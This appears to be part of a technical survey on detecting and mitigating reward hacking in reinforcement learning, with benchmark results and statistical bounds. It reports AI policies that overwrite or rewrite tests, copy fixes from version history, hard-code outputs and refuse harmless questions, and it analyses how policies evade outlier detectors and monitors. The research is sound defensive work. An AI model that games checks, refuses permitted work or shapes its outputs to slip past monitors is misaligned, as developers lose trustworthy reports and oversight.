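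Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between reward models tracks quality. They trained two reward models that differed only in random seed, using the same comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model. On ordinary SFT responses, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality, with a correlation of −0.05 with the gold score. They then used Adv-RM to train a policy to search for responses that one reward model scores highly and the other scores very low. On these responses, the correlation was −0.70. Part of that comes from the search itself, which holds the first model's score above a threshold. More disagreement then mostly means a lower score from the second model, which was trained on the gold model's labels. The contrast still fits the calculation above, in which disagreement helps detect gibberish but not flattery.

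Adv-RM is mainly meant to repair reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the responses it found to the training data, each labeled as worse than an ordinary SFT response, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, with about three times as much compute. The researchers acknowledge that the search can miss a bad response if every reward model in the ensemble scores it highly.

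### Exploits that do stand out

Adv-RM is also the best recent evidence in favor of outlier detection, because it found bizarre exploits in some of the strongest reward models of the time. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. Human judges rated the higher-scoring response as worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs respectively. Almost any sensible representation would separate such responses from an SFT sample.

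Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce strange exploits. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Human judges confirmed only 18% to 24% of the resulting pairs, and the over-trained policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. But the repetition and rambling that Miao and colleagues caught came from standard PPO, so a policy can learn strange exploits without a dedicated search.

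Miao and colleagues also caught needless refusals. Refusals use ordinary wording, and a well-behaved SFT model often refuses dangerous requests, so a refusal is strange only as a reply to a harmless question. A detector that looks at the response alone could easily miss a needless refusal. A detector can catch it if its representation includes the prompt, as InfoRM's does, or if it has a separate baseline for each prompt, as the energy-loss method does.

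These exploits differ from flattery and false confidence mostly in where the reward model's error came from. Gibberish lies outside both the comparisons and the SFT sample, so the reward model has to extrapolate and the response looks like an outlier. Errors from extrapolation tend to be specific to one model, and the attacks that worked on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. False confidence scores well because people reward it, so reward models trained on different data learn the same error, and the SFT responses used as the baseline for outlier detection probably contain it too.

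The boundary can shift during training because a policy can take a common behavior to an extreme. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy did this with response length under the weaker KL penalty.

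## Comparing whole policies instead of single responses

A policy that agrees with mistaken users in 45% of its responses instead of 10% may never write a response that looks unusual. The change in how often it agrees only shows up across many responses. Suppose someone can recognize agreement and samples 25 responses to users who are wrong. Raising an alarm when at least 7 agree gives a false-positive rate just under 1% and catches the changed policy 97% of the time. By the limit derived earlier, a detector that checks one response at a time could flag at most a tenth of the agreeable responses.

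### How many responses a batch needs

Batches help because averages vary less than single responses. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among reference responses, the average of $n$ independent responses has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. A test with a 1% false-positive rate raises an alarm when this average is more than $2.33/\sqrt n$ above the reference mean. To cross that line 95% of the time, the policy's true average has to lie another $1.64/\sqrt n$ higher. A shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in a known direction therefore requires

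$$n = \frac{(2.326+1.645)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.8}{\delta^2}.$$

| Shift $\delta$ | Single responses flagged at a 1% false-positive rate | Batch size for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 63 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 394 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1,580 |

The formula assumes that the reference mean is known precisely. If developers estimate it from a batch of the same size, both batches have to be twice as large. Developers also need more responses if they don't know the direction of the shift. With 128 features, a chi-squared test on the batch average needs about 7,800 responses to detect a shift of 0.1, roughly five times as many as when the direction is known. Testing the average is still far better than testing responses separately. In the earlier calculation, a shift of three standard deviations hidden among 100 features triggered an alarm for only 5% of single responses,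 but a batch of eight would reveal it 95% of the time.

### Finding a change without judging it

The sample size doesn't indicate whether a shift is good or bad, so a batch test raises false alarms on better answers just as single-response detectors do. Larger batches make this problem worse because, with enough responses, the test detects any change, and all useful training changes the policy.

One partial remedy is to tolerate small changes, as Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, proposed. Their test gives two models the same prompts, scores the responses for something like toxicity, and treats the comparison as a series of bets. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the earlier prompts, bets on how the two models' scores will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

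$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the old and new models' responses and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated difference. If the models differ by no more than $\epsilon$, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as it does. If wealth grows by 3% per prompt, that takes about 100 prompts.

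Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3 to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. They also compared Llama3 with Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, on translation quality. The test detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples, although the change was an improvement. The tolerance limits how large a change can be, whatever its direction. Ignoring direction is a minor problem for toxicity, since the score shows which model is worse. It is a harder problem for reward hacking because developers have no such score for the true reward. Richter and colleagues add that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

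Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. They study training in which an automatic verifier, such as a set of tests for code, accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. They compare two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, so the complete training record, including every response and all the model's parameters, has the same probability distribution in both worlds. Any monitor that uses only this record therefore has a detection rate equal to its false-positive rate.

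The proof allows any accepted response to be right or wrong. It doesn't rule out a detector that uses outside knowledge, such as the assumption that hacked policies behave less like a trusted policy than good ones do. Comparing policies can reveal hacking only as far as that assumption holds.

### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced the first benchmark to test this assumption on whole policies. The researchers trained agents in simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on one of nine proxy rewards and tracked the true reward. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road network.

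| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
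| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The last two columns describe what happened as the models grew, with parameter counts varying by a factor of 100 to 10,000. True reward fell for five proxies, and for four of them it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, small models let a car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed traffic, while larger models stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but average commute time also rose because the stopped car never arrived. In most tasks the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even for the trained agents, so a positive correlation didn't rule out hacking.

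Results on the glucose task got worse without a sudden change. Larger models reduced the patient's health risk but gave more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues used cost as the true reward because they took the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Whether a policy counts as hacking depends on whose goals define the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* also simulates glucose control, but it makes health the true reward and uses a proxy that puts saving money on insulin first.

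Training time matters as well as model size. In Riverraid, training longer on the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight eventually lowered the true reward, although using larger models didn't.

### Polynomaly

Sudden changes are a problem for developers who extrapolate from smaller models, because those models may show no sign of the strategy that larger ones adopt. Pan and colleagues therefore built Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector must classify policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. The detector is given one trusted policy for comparison, a small or medium-sized model with acceptable but not maximal reward.

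Their detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals, every ten steps in traffic and every step in the COVID simulator. At each pause they compare the unknown policy's action probabilities $P$ with the probabilities $Q$ that the trusted policy would have in the same situation. They use two distances, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M),\quad M=\tfrac12(P+Q), \qquad H=\tfrac12\sum_a\big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\big)^2.$$

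If the unknown policy brakes with probability 0.9 where the trusted one brakes with probability 0.1, $H$ is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's outlier score is either the mean of these distances over the run or their range, the largest minus the smallest.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
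| Merging, partial coverage | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong quantity | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong quantity | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The percentages are AUROCs. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On each task, at least one detector reached 71% or higher, but choosing the right one would require the labels that the detector is supposed to predict.

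The COVID results suggest why the choice of statistic matters. A policy could act like the trusted one on 195 of 200 days, with a distance of 0.01, but impose drastic restrictions on the other five, with a distance of 0.9. Its mean distance would be about 0.03 and its range 0.89. A harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day has a range of zero but a higher mean, so averaging would make it look more suspicious than the policy that does harm on only five days.

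These numbers are also very imprecise. The merging task with wrong weights has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so an AUROC of 81.0% means that the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. All three detectors scored 0.824 on this task, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. Five of the 15 reported F-1 scores are no better than the score from flagging every policy.

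The labels are another weakness. One author labeled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous cases. At least 70% of the policies count as problematic in each of the two tasks with wrong weights, yet one of those tasks must use the traffic proxy for which true reward didn't fall as models grew. In that task, "problematic" may mean mediocre compared with the other policies, which a detector of reward hacking has no particular reason to notice.

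### Similar actions, different outcomes

Even a perfect measure of distance between actions could miss serious hacking, because small differences in action can add up. Suppose the trusted policy makes an irreversible mistake with probability 0.1% at each step, and the unknown policy makes it with probability 1%. The Hellinger distance at each step is only about 0.002, but after 200 steps the trusted policy has an 18% chance of having made the mistake and the unknown policy has an 87% chance. If both policies act alike after the mistake, comparing their later actions won't distinguish them.

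*Correlated Proxies* gives a realistic example from the glucose simulator. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy has similar action probabilities, but its patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore recommends comparing the situations that policies reach. It does this with the occupancy measure,

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big],$$

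which is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

The idea follows from the paper's definition of reward hacking, which assumes that the proxy and true reward are positively correlated, with correlation $r$, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Among ordinary human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp forever, so their behavior doesn't show whether higher average speed still goes with shorter commutes when someone does.

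This leads to a guarantee. Let $G$ and $\tilde G$ be a policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{base}})}\Big), \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{base}}(s,a)}-1\Big].$$

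A policy that drops half of the base policy's behavior and doubles the probability of the rest has a chi-squared divergence of 1. With $r=0.8$, the subtracted term is 0.6, so any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. Visiting states that are rare under the base policy can raise this term much more. If a policy spends 1% of its time in a state that the base policy visits one time in a million, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and the subtracted term rises to 6.

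ORPO, the training method based on this bound, subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. It estimates the divergence with a classifier trained to distinguish one policy's states and actions from the other's. The table compares the median true reward over five training runs. In the "RLHF" setting, the policy is a language model, and a large reward model serves as the true reward. In the tomato-watering setting, a robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

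| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
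| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The biggest difference is in glucose control, where penalizing actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while penalizing visited states did nearly as well as training on the true reward. Each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer couldn't measure true reward directly. The experiments also test distance as a way to prevent hacking, so they don't show how well distance would sort Polynomaly's policies.

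For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, because the state is the prompt and the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its early actions then affect the states it encounters later.

The guarantee has the same limitation as methods that use other distances, because its subtracted term grows with any departure from the base policy, good or bad. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for every $r$ between 0 and 1 there is an environment where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but the bound is at most zero for every policy.

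Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve the bound by working out the worst true reward that fits a given correlation. In the notation above, their guarantee is

$$G \ge r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde G^2}.$$

With $r=0.8$, $\chi^2=1$ and a proxy gain of 0.9, the newer bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 from the older bound. Policies trained with this method had better worst-case returns than ORPO policies in all five environments tested. The method still needs a value for $r$, which developers have to guess when they can't observe the true reward.

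### How hacking starts in language models

Pan and colleagues found sudden changes between models of different sizes, but someone monitoring a single training run needs to know how quickly hacking develops during it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known flaws in a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 when a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The judge's score without the bonus served as the true reward.

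Hacking developed in six of eight runs. The researchers defined its onset as the step where the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. Because "clearly" and "common" are matters of degree, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent onset step. Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478 and tended to come earlier when good answers already tended to have the feature. In five of the six runs, the exploit then spread rapidly, with its frequency rising by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was a bonus for a rigid format, where the onset varied from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. Qwen3-4B produced this format only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

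The early stage of reward hacking can also be misleading. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two models on programming problems where they could try to rewrite the tests. The models tried and failed to do this for about ten steps, mostly solved the problems honestly for about 15 more, then returned to hacking and succeeded. The pattern held across five random seeds. A developer who checked at step 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

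*SimHack* (2026), which predicts the onset of reward hacking before training begins, defines onset as the first step at which half of the sampled responses are hacks. A batch test could detect the hacking much earlier. If a detector can recognize the exploit, about 280 responses are enough to show that the share of responses using it has risen from 1% to 5%.

### Detection since Polynomaly

Recent benchmarks have mostly moved from comparing policies to reading transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, the recent benchmark closest to Polynomaly's approach. It follows Pan and colleagues in treating hacking as an anomaly, but its detectors are language models that read coding sessions. Software engineers reviewed TRACE's 517 synthetic sessions, 249 of which are clean. GPT-5.2 had an F-1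 score of 45% when it read sessions one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups.

Comparison helped less when more of the sessions in a group were hacked. As the share of clean sessions fell from 90% to 25%, every model got worse at identifying the type of hack. This resembles masking, and it suggests that comparison may work less well for monitoring late in training, when most of a policy's responses may be exploits.

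*RH-Detect*, by Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), combines eleven datasets and asks language models to judge one transcript at a time. On the 5,021 transcripts used for the main test, the best model had an AUROC of 0.962. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets with long, tool-using sessions, one of which is TRACE. These scores are far above Polynomaly's, but the tasks differ. A language model reading a transcript can recognize a rewritten test as cheating, whereas Polynomaly's detectors measure only distance.

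Reading an agent's actions can also fail to reveal an exploit. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench, some agents looked up the correct fix in a project's version history and copied it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it routine until they described the exploit. Their tool finds unfamiliar exploits by comparing groups of agents. It summarizes each action, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights regions where one group's actions are denser than the others'. People then read examples from those regions and decide whether anything is wrong.

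On another programming benchmark, Commit0, Hodoscope highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 read the version history, an exploit nobody had reported before. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost more than 12 points. Across three tests, reviewers using the tool's suggested order would reach a confirmed exploit after one to four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. Removing the comparison between groups raised the tool's average from 4 to 62 actions on one benchmark but hardly changed it on the other two.

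Zhong and colleagues don't label differences as good or bad, since many reflect legitimate strategies. Their method also depends on differences between groups, so if every model in the comparison flatters its users about equally often, flattery won't stand out on the map.

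## When the policy is trained against the detector

A detector's error rates hold for the kind of responses that developers tested it on. Once its output influences training, the policy's responses start to depend on the detector, and the old error rates may no longer apply. If training removes the exploits that the detector flags, most of the remaining exploits will be ones it accepts, even if the policy has no information about the detector and no strategy for avoiding it.

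### Watching, selecting and rewarding

Developers can watch an outlier score, use it to decide when to stop training or which version of the policy to keep, or add it to the reward. Miao and colleagues do all three with the same Mahalanobis distance. MOP tracks hacking and helps to choose a stopping point, and the IBL penalty lowers the reward of responses with a large distance.

Running a detector doesn't affect how the policy is trained until developers act on the results. Suppose a reward model has ten exploitable flaws and the detector reveals six. If developers fix those six and train again, the policy can gain undeserved reward only through the four that the detector misses.

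Stopping runs and selecting among finished policies act more directly. If developers stop a run when alarms increase, a policy with a conspicuous exploit gets less training, while one with a smooth exploit gets the full amount. Selecting among finished policies has a similar effect. Suppose 40 of 100 training runs end in honest policies, 40 in conspicuous hacking and 20 in smooth hacking, and a test passes 99% of the honest and smooth policies but only 5% of the conspicuous ones. Selection then reduces the share of policies that hack from 60% to 36%, but it raises the share of hacking policies that hack smoothly from 33% to 91%.

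Putting the score into the reward goes further, because training then searches for responses that score well. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example in which one training run in ten produces an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass a test. If developers discard each model that fails and train a new one until one passes, Bayes' rule gives that model a 50% chance of being aligned. If they add the test to the training objective, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, the chance is probably still about 10%, though this figure is a judgement about how training behaves.

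Selecting models this way is expensive because only 18% pass in the example, so developers need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. The calculation holds only if runs succeed or fail independently, but policies trained on the same reward model would probably find many of the same exploits.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can also make good models more common. With either approach, the odds that a passing model is good are

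$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

In the post's example, this is $9 \times \tfrac19 = 1$. Suppose training on the test made the test useless, so the first ratio fell to 1, but raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%. The final model would then have a 60% chance of being good, compared with 50% under selection. This could happen with reward hacking if most exploits were conspicuous and a penalty removed them.

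### Errors with a pattern

Two detectors can have the same detection rate and still perform very differently inside a reward. Suppose half of the SFT model's responses are honest and earn 0.5. The other half use five exploits, equally often, and earn 1 unless the detector flags them, in which case they earn 0. One detector catches each exploit 80% of the time at random. The other always catches four of the exploits and never catches the fifth. Both have a detection rate of 80% and no false alarms. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.25$, the best policy has these properties:

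| Detector in the reward | Responses that are exploits | Detection rate on those exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | – |
| Random misses | 23% | 80% |
| Always misses one exploit | 61% | 7% |

Both detectors help. But when a detector's misses follow a pattern, the policy learns to concentrate on the exploit that still earns reward, and the detection rate falls from 80% before training to 7% afterwards.

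An experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, supports this. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalized responses that a monitor flagged. They simulated some of the monitors by randomly flipping correct labels until accuracy fell to 90% or 70%. These simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at both suppressing hacking and preserving performance. With the 90% monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for hacking, compared with about 1.25 for an attempt to solve the problem.

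An outlier detector's misses are systematic. It accepts every response within a certain distance of the reference sample, so an exploit that stays within that distance goes undetected however many times the policy uses it.

### The reward available inside the accepted region

We can calculate how much reward a policy can gain without leaving the region that a Mahalanobis detector accepts. Suppose the reward is linear in the representation, $r(s)=w^\top s$, and the reference sample has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Among reference responses, the reward has a standard deviation of $\sigma_r=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. If the detector accepts every response with $D(s)\le c$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

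$$w^\top(s-\mu)\;\le\;\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\;\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}\;\le\;c\,\sigma_r.$$

The largest gain is therefore $c$ standard deviations of reward, which a response reaches at $s=\mu+c\,\Sigma w/\sigma_r$. With 100 features and a 99% threshold, $c$ is $\sqrt{135.8}$, or about 11.7.

A response could gain that much only if it were exactly average in every other direction, which real responses never are. Typical values in the other 99 directions use up about 99 of the 135.8 that the threshold allows, leaving 36.8, which permits a gain of $\sqrt{36.8}$, or about six standard deviations. If rewards were normally distributed, only about one SFT response in 1.6 billion would score that high.

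Whether the extra reward is harmful depends on how quality changes that far out. Some features, such as detail, improve answers only up to a point. Let $z$ be the proxy reward in standard deviations above the SFT average, and let quality be $z - z^2/4$. Quality peaks at $z=2$ and falls to zero at $z=4$. Among SFT responses, proxy reward and quality have a correlation of 0.94, so the reward model would look excellent before training.

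| Features | Largest gain, others exactly average | Largest gain, others typical | Quality at the gain in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 6.1 | −3.1 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 10.4 | −16.6 |

The average SFT response has a quality of −0.25. A detector that measures only the reward direction stops the policy near its peak quality, while one with 100 features lets it continue until its answers are much worse than they were at the start.

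More features give a policy more room to move undetected because the threshold has to allow for ordinary variation in all of them. For $d$ features, the squared distance of a normal response averages $d$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. A 99% threshold sits about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and a policy can use that whole margin to move in the direction that raises its reward. The distance it can move grows roughly as $1.8\,d^{1/4}$, so sixteen times as many features about double it. The same slack lets bad points shift a mean unnoticed in Diakonikolas and Kane's analysis, described earlier.

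These figures apply to single responses. If a policy moved all its responses six standard deviations along the reward direction and let the other features vary normally, a 100-feature detector would flag just under half of them. At three standard deviations, it would flag about 5%, as calculated earlier. Developers could prevent such shifts by also limiting the reward itself, but training is supposed to raise reward, so the limit would also hold back genuine improvement.

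### When a penalty still helps

A penalty can stop a policy before it reaches the edge of the accepted region, if it is strong enough. Suppose the reward falls by $\gamma$ for each unit of Mahalanobis distance, the form that IBL takes. With one feature, any $\gamma$ above $\sigma_r$ removes the incentive to move at all. With 100 features, a typical response already lies about ten units from the centre, and moving in one more direction hardly changes its distance at first. If the other 99 features keep typical values, the best gain is

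$$z = \sqrt{\frac{99}{(\gamma/\sigma_r)^2-1}}.$$

A penalty of $2\sigma_r$ still lets the policy gain 5.7 standard deviations. At $5\sigma_r$ the policy stops at 2.0, almost exactly where quality peaks in the example, and at $10\sigma_r$ it stops at 1.0, before the peak. The right penalty therefore helps a lot here, but choosing it requires some measure of the true reward.

The guarantee from *Correlated Proxies*, described earlier, also suggests how strong a penalty should be. As Liu and colleagues summarize it, the penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ should be $\sigma_r\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. In the quality example this strength is a third of a standard deviation. Shifting a normal distribution by $\delta$ standard deviations gives $\chi^2=e^{\delta^2}-1$, so the bound guarantees improvement as long as

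$$\delta > \tfrac13\sqrt{e^{\delta^2}-1},$$

which holds up to about $\delta=1.9$. The shifted policy actually stays better than the SFT model until $\delta=4$, so the guarantee is cautious. It ends long before the six standard deviations that the detector accepts.

The penalty also has to be large compared with the reward for a successful exploit. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts such as hard-coding the expected outputs. Their detector uses the model's internal states to give each solution a score $\psi$ between 0 and 1. The reward was $R-\lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. They kept the detector fixed during training and measured the results on new problems.

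| Penalty $\lambda$ | Passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |

With $\lambda=0.5$, a shortcut still receives a reward of 0.5 even when the detector is certain of it, while an honest attempt that fails receives about 0. Cheating is therefore rewarded more than failing honestly, however accurate the detector is. When Jiang and colleagues continued training with $\lambda=1$, cheating fell to 0.0% of passing solutions between steps 260 and 360.

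This is good evidence that a fixed detector can keep working as a training penalty for hundreds of steps. It applies most directly to exploits that someone can define in advance, because the detector learned from about 20,000 labelled shortcuts and an outlier detector has no such examples. Monitors used as training signals can lose their value, and Jiang and colleagues caution that longer training or stronger policies might make this happen sooner.

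### Corruption chosen after seeing the data

Robust statistics formalizes the difference between a fixed set of exploits and a policy that has adapted. In Huber's model, an adversary chooses a distribution of bad points, and each point in the sample comes from it with probability $\varepsilon$. An *oblivious* adversary chooses a share $\varepsilon$ of the points and their bad values before anyone draws the clean data, and may coordinate those values. An *adaptive* adversary sees the clean data before choosing which points to replace and with what values.

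*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) examines how much difference this foresight makes. The task resembles the batch tests in the previous section. Given $n$ samples with $d$ features, a tester has to decide whether the true mean is zero or at least $\alpha$ away from it in an unknown direction. With clean data, the tester can add up the samples and check whether the sum is unusually long, which takes about $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$ samples.

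One bad sample can defeat this test if the adversary sees the others. With 1,000 samples, 10,000 features and a real shift of 0.5, the shift adds 250,000 to the squared length of the samples' sum. The sum is about 3,200 long, mostly because of random variation, and a typical sample has a length of 100. An adaptive adversary can point a sample of that length directly against the sum, which lowers the squared length by about $2\times100\times3{,}200=640{,}000$, more than enough to hide the shift. An adversary who has to pick the direction before seeing the other samples typically changes it by only about 6,000. The bad sample has an ordinary length in both cases, so discarding distant points wouldn't remove it.

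Better tests resist both adversaries but need more data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Canonne and colleagues show that the best possible test needs

$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{d\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^4}\right)$$

samples against an adaptive adversary. Against an oblivious one, the second term shrinks to $d\varepsilon^3/\alpha^4$, but a third quantity also sets a minimum: the smaller of $d\varepsilon/\alpha^2$ and $(d\varepsilon/\alpha^4)^{2/3}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, 5% bad data and 10,000 features, the two requirements come to 250,000 and about 29,000 samples. With a million features they are 25 million and 1.25 million, a ratio of 20. When the number of features is large enough, the ratio is always $1/\varepsilon$.

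The oblivious adversary in this theory knows the test and the distribution of clean data. Its only disadvantage is that it can't see the actual sample, so the gap comes from hiding the sample, not from keeping the detector's design secret. Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping the training data secret could partly defend against poisoning.

The gap also has limits. Estimating a mean, rather than testing it, takes about the same amount of data against either adversary. Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that fast algorithms need the larger sample in both cases, so a practical detector may not benefit from the adversary's ignorance. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that adaptivity never increases the necessary sample by more than a polynomial factor. The method is to collect a larger sample and run the original algorithm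 on a random subset, so that the adversary can see the whole sample but can't predict which points the algorithm will use.

Reinforcement learning isn't an adversary in this sense, because it has no direct access to the reference sample. But thousands of updates against the same detector could adapt a policy to accidental features of that sample. Developers could reduce this risk by collecting a large pool of SFT responses and drawing a new random subset for each training round. Blanc and Valiant's guarantee would require an enormous pool, since the pool size in their general bound grows with the fourth power of the subset's size, but they recommend trying random subsets anyway. The method removes only the advantage of seeing the sample, so it wouldn't stop a smooth exploit that looks normal in almost every subset.

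### Adversarial Reward Auditing

If a policy will adapt to its detector, developers can let it do so in advance and train the detector on the results. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with two competing models while the reward model stays fixed.

The Hacker is a policy that starts from the SFT model. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

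$$r(x,y) + 0.5\,\ln A(x,y),$$

with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. A response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05, and one that it considers 20% likely loses 0.80. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest responses, and on older ones that had fooled it, so that it doesn't forget earlier exploits.

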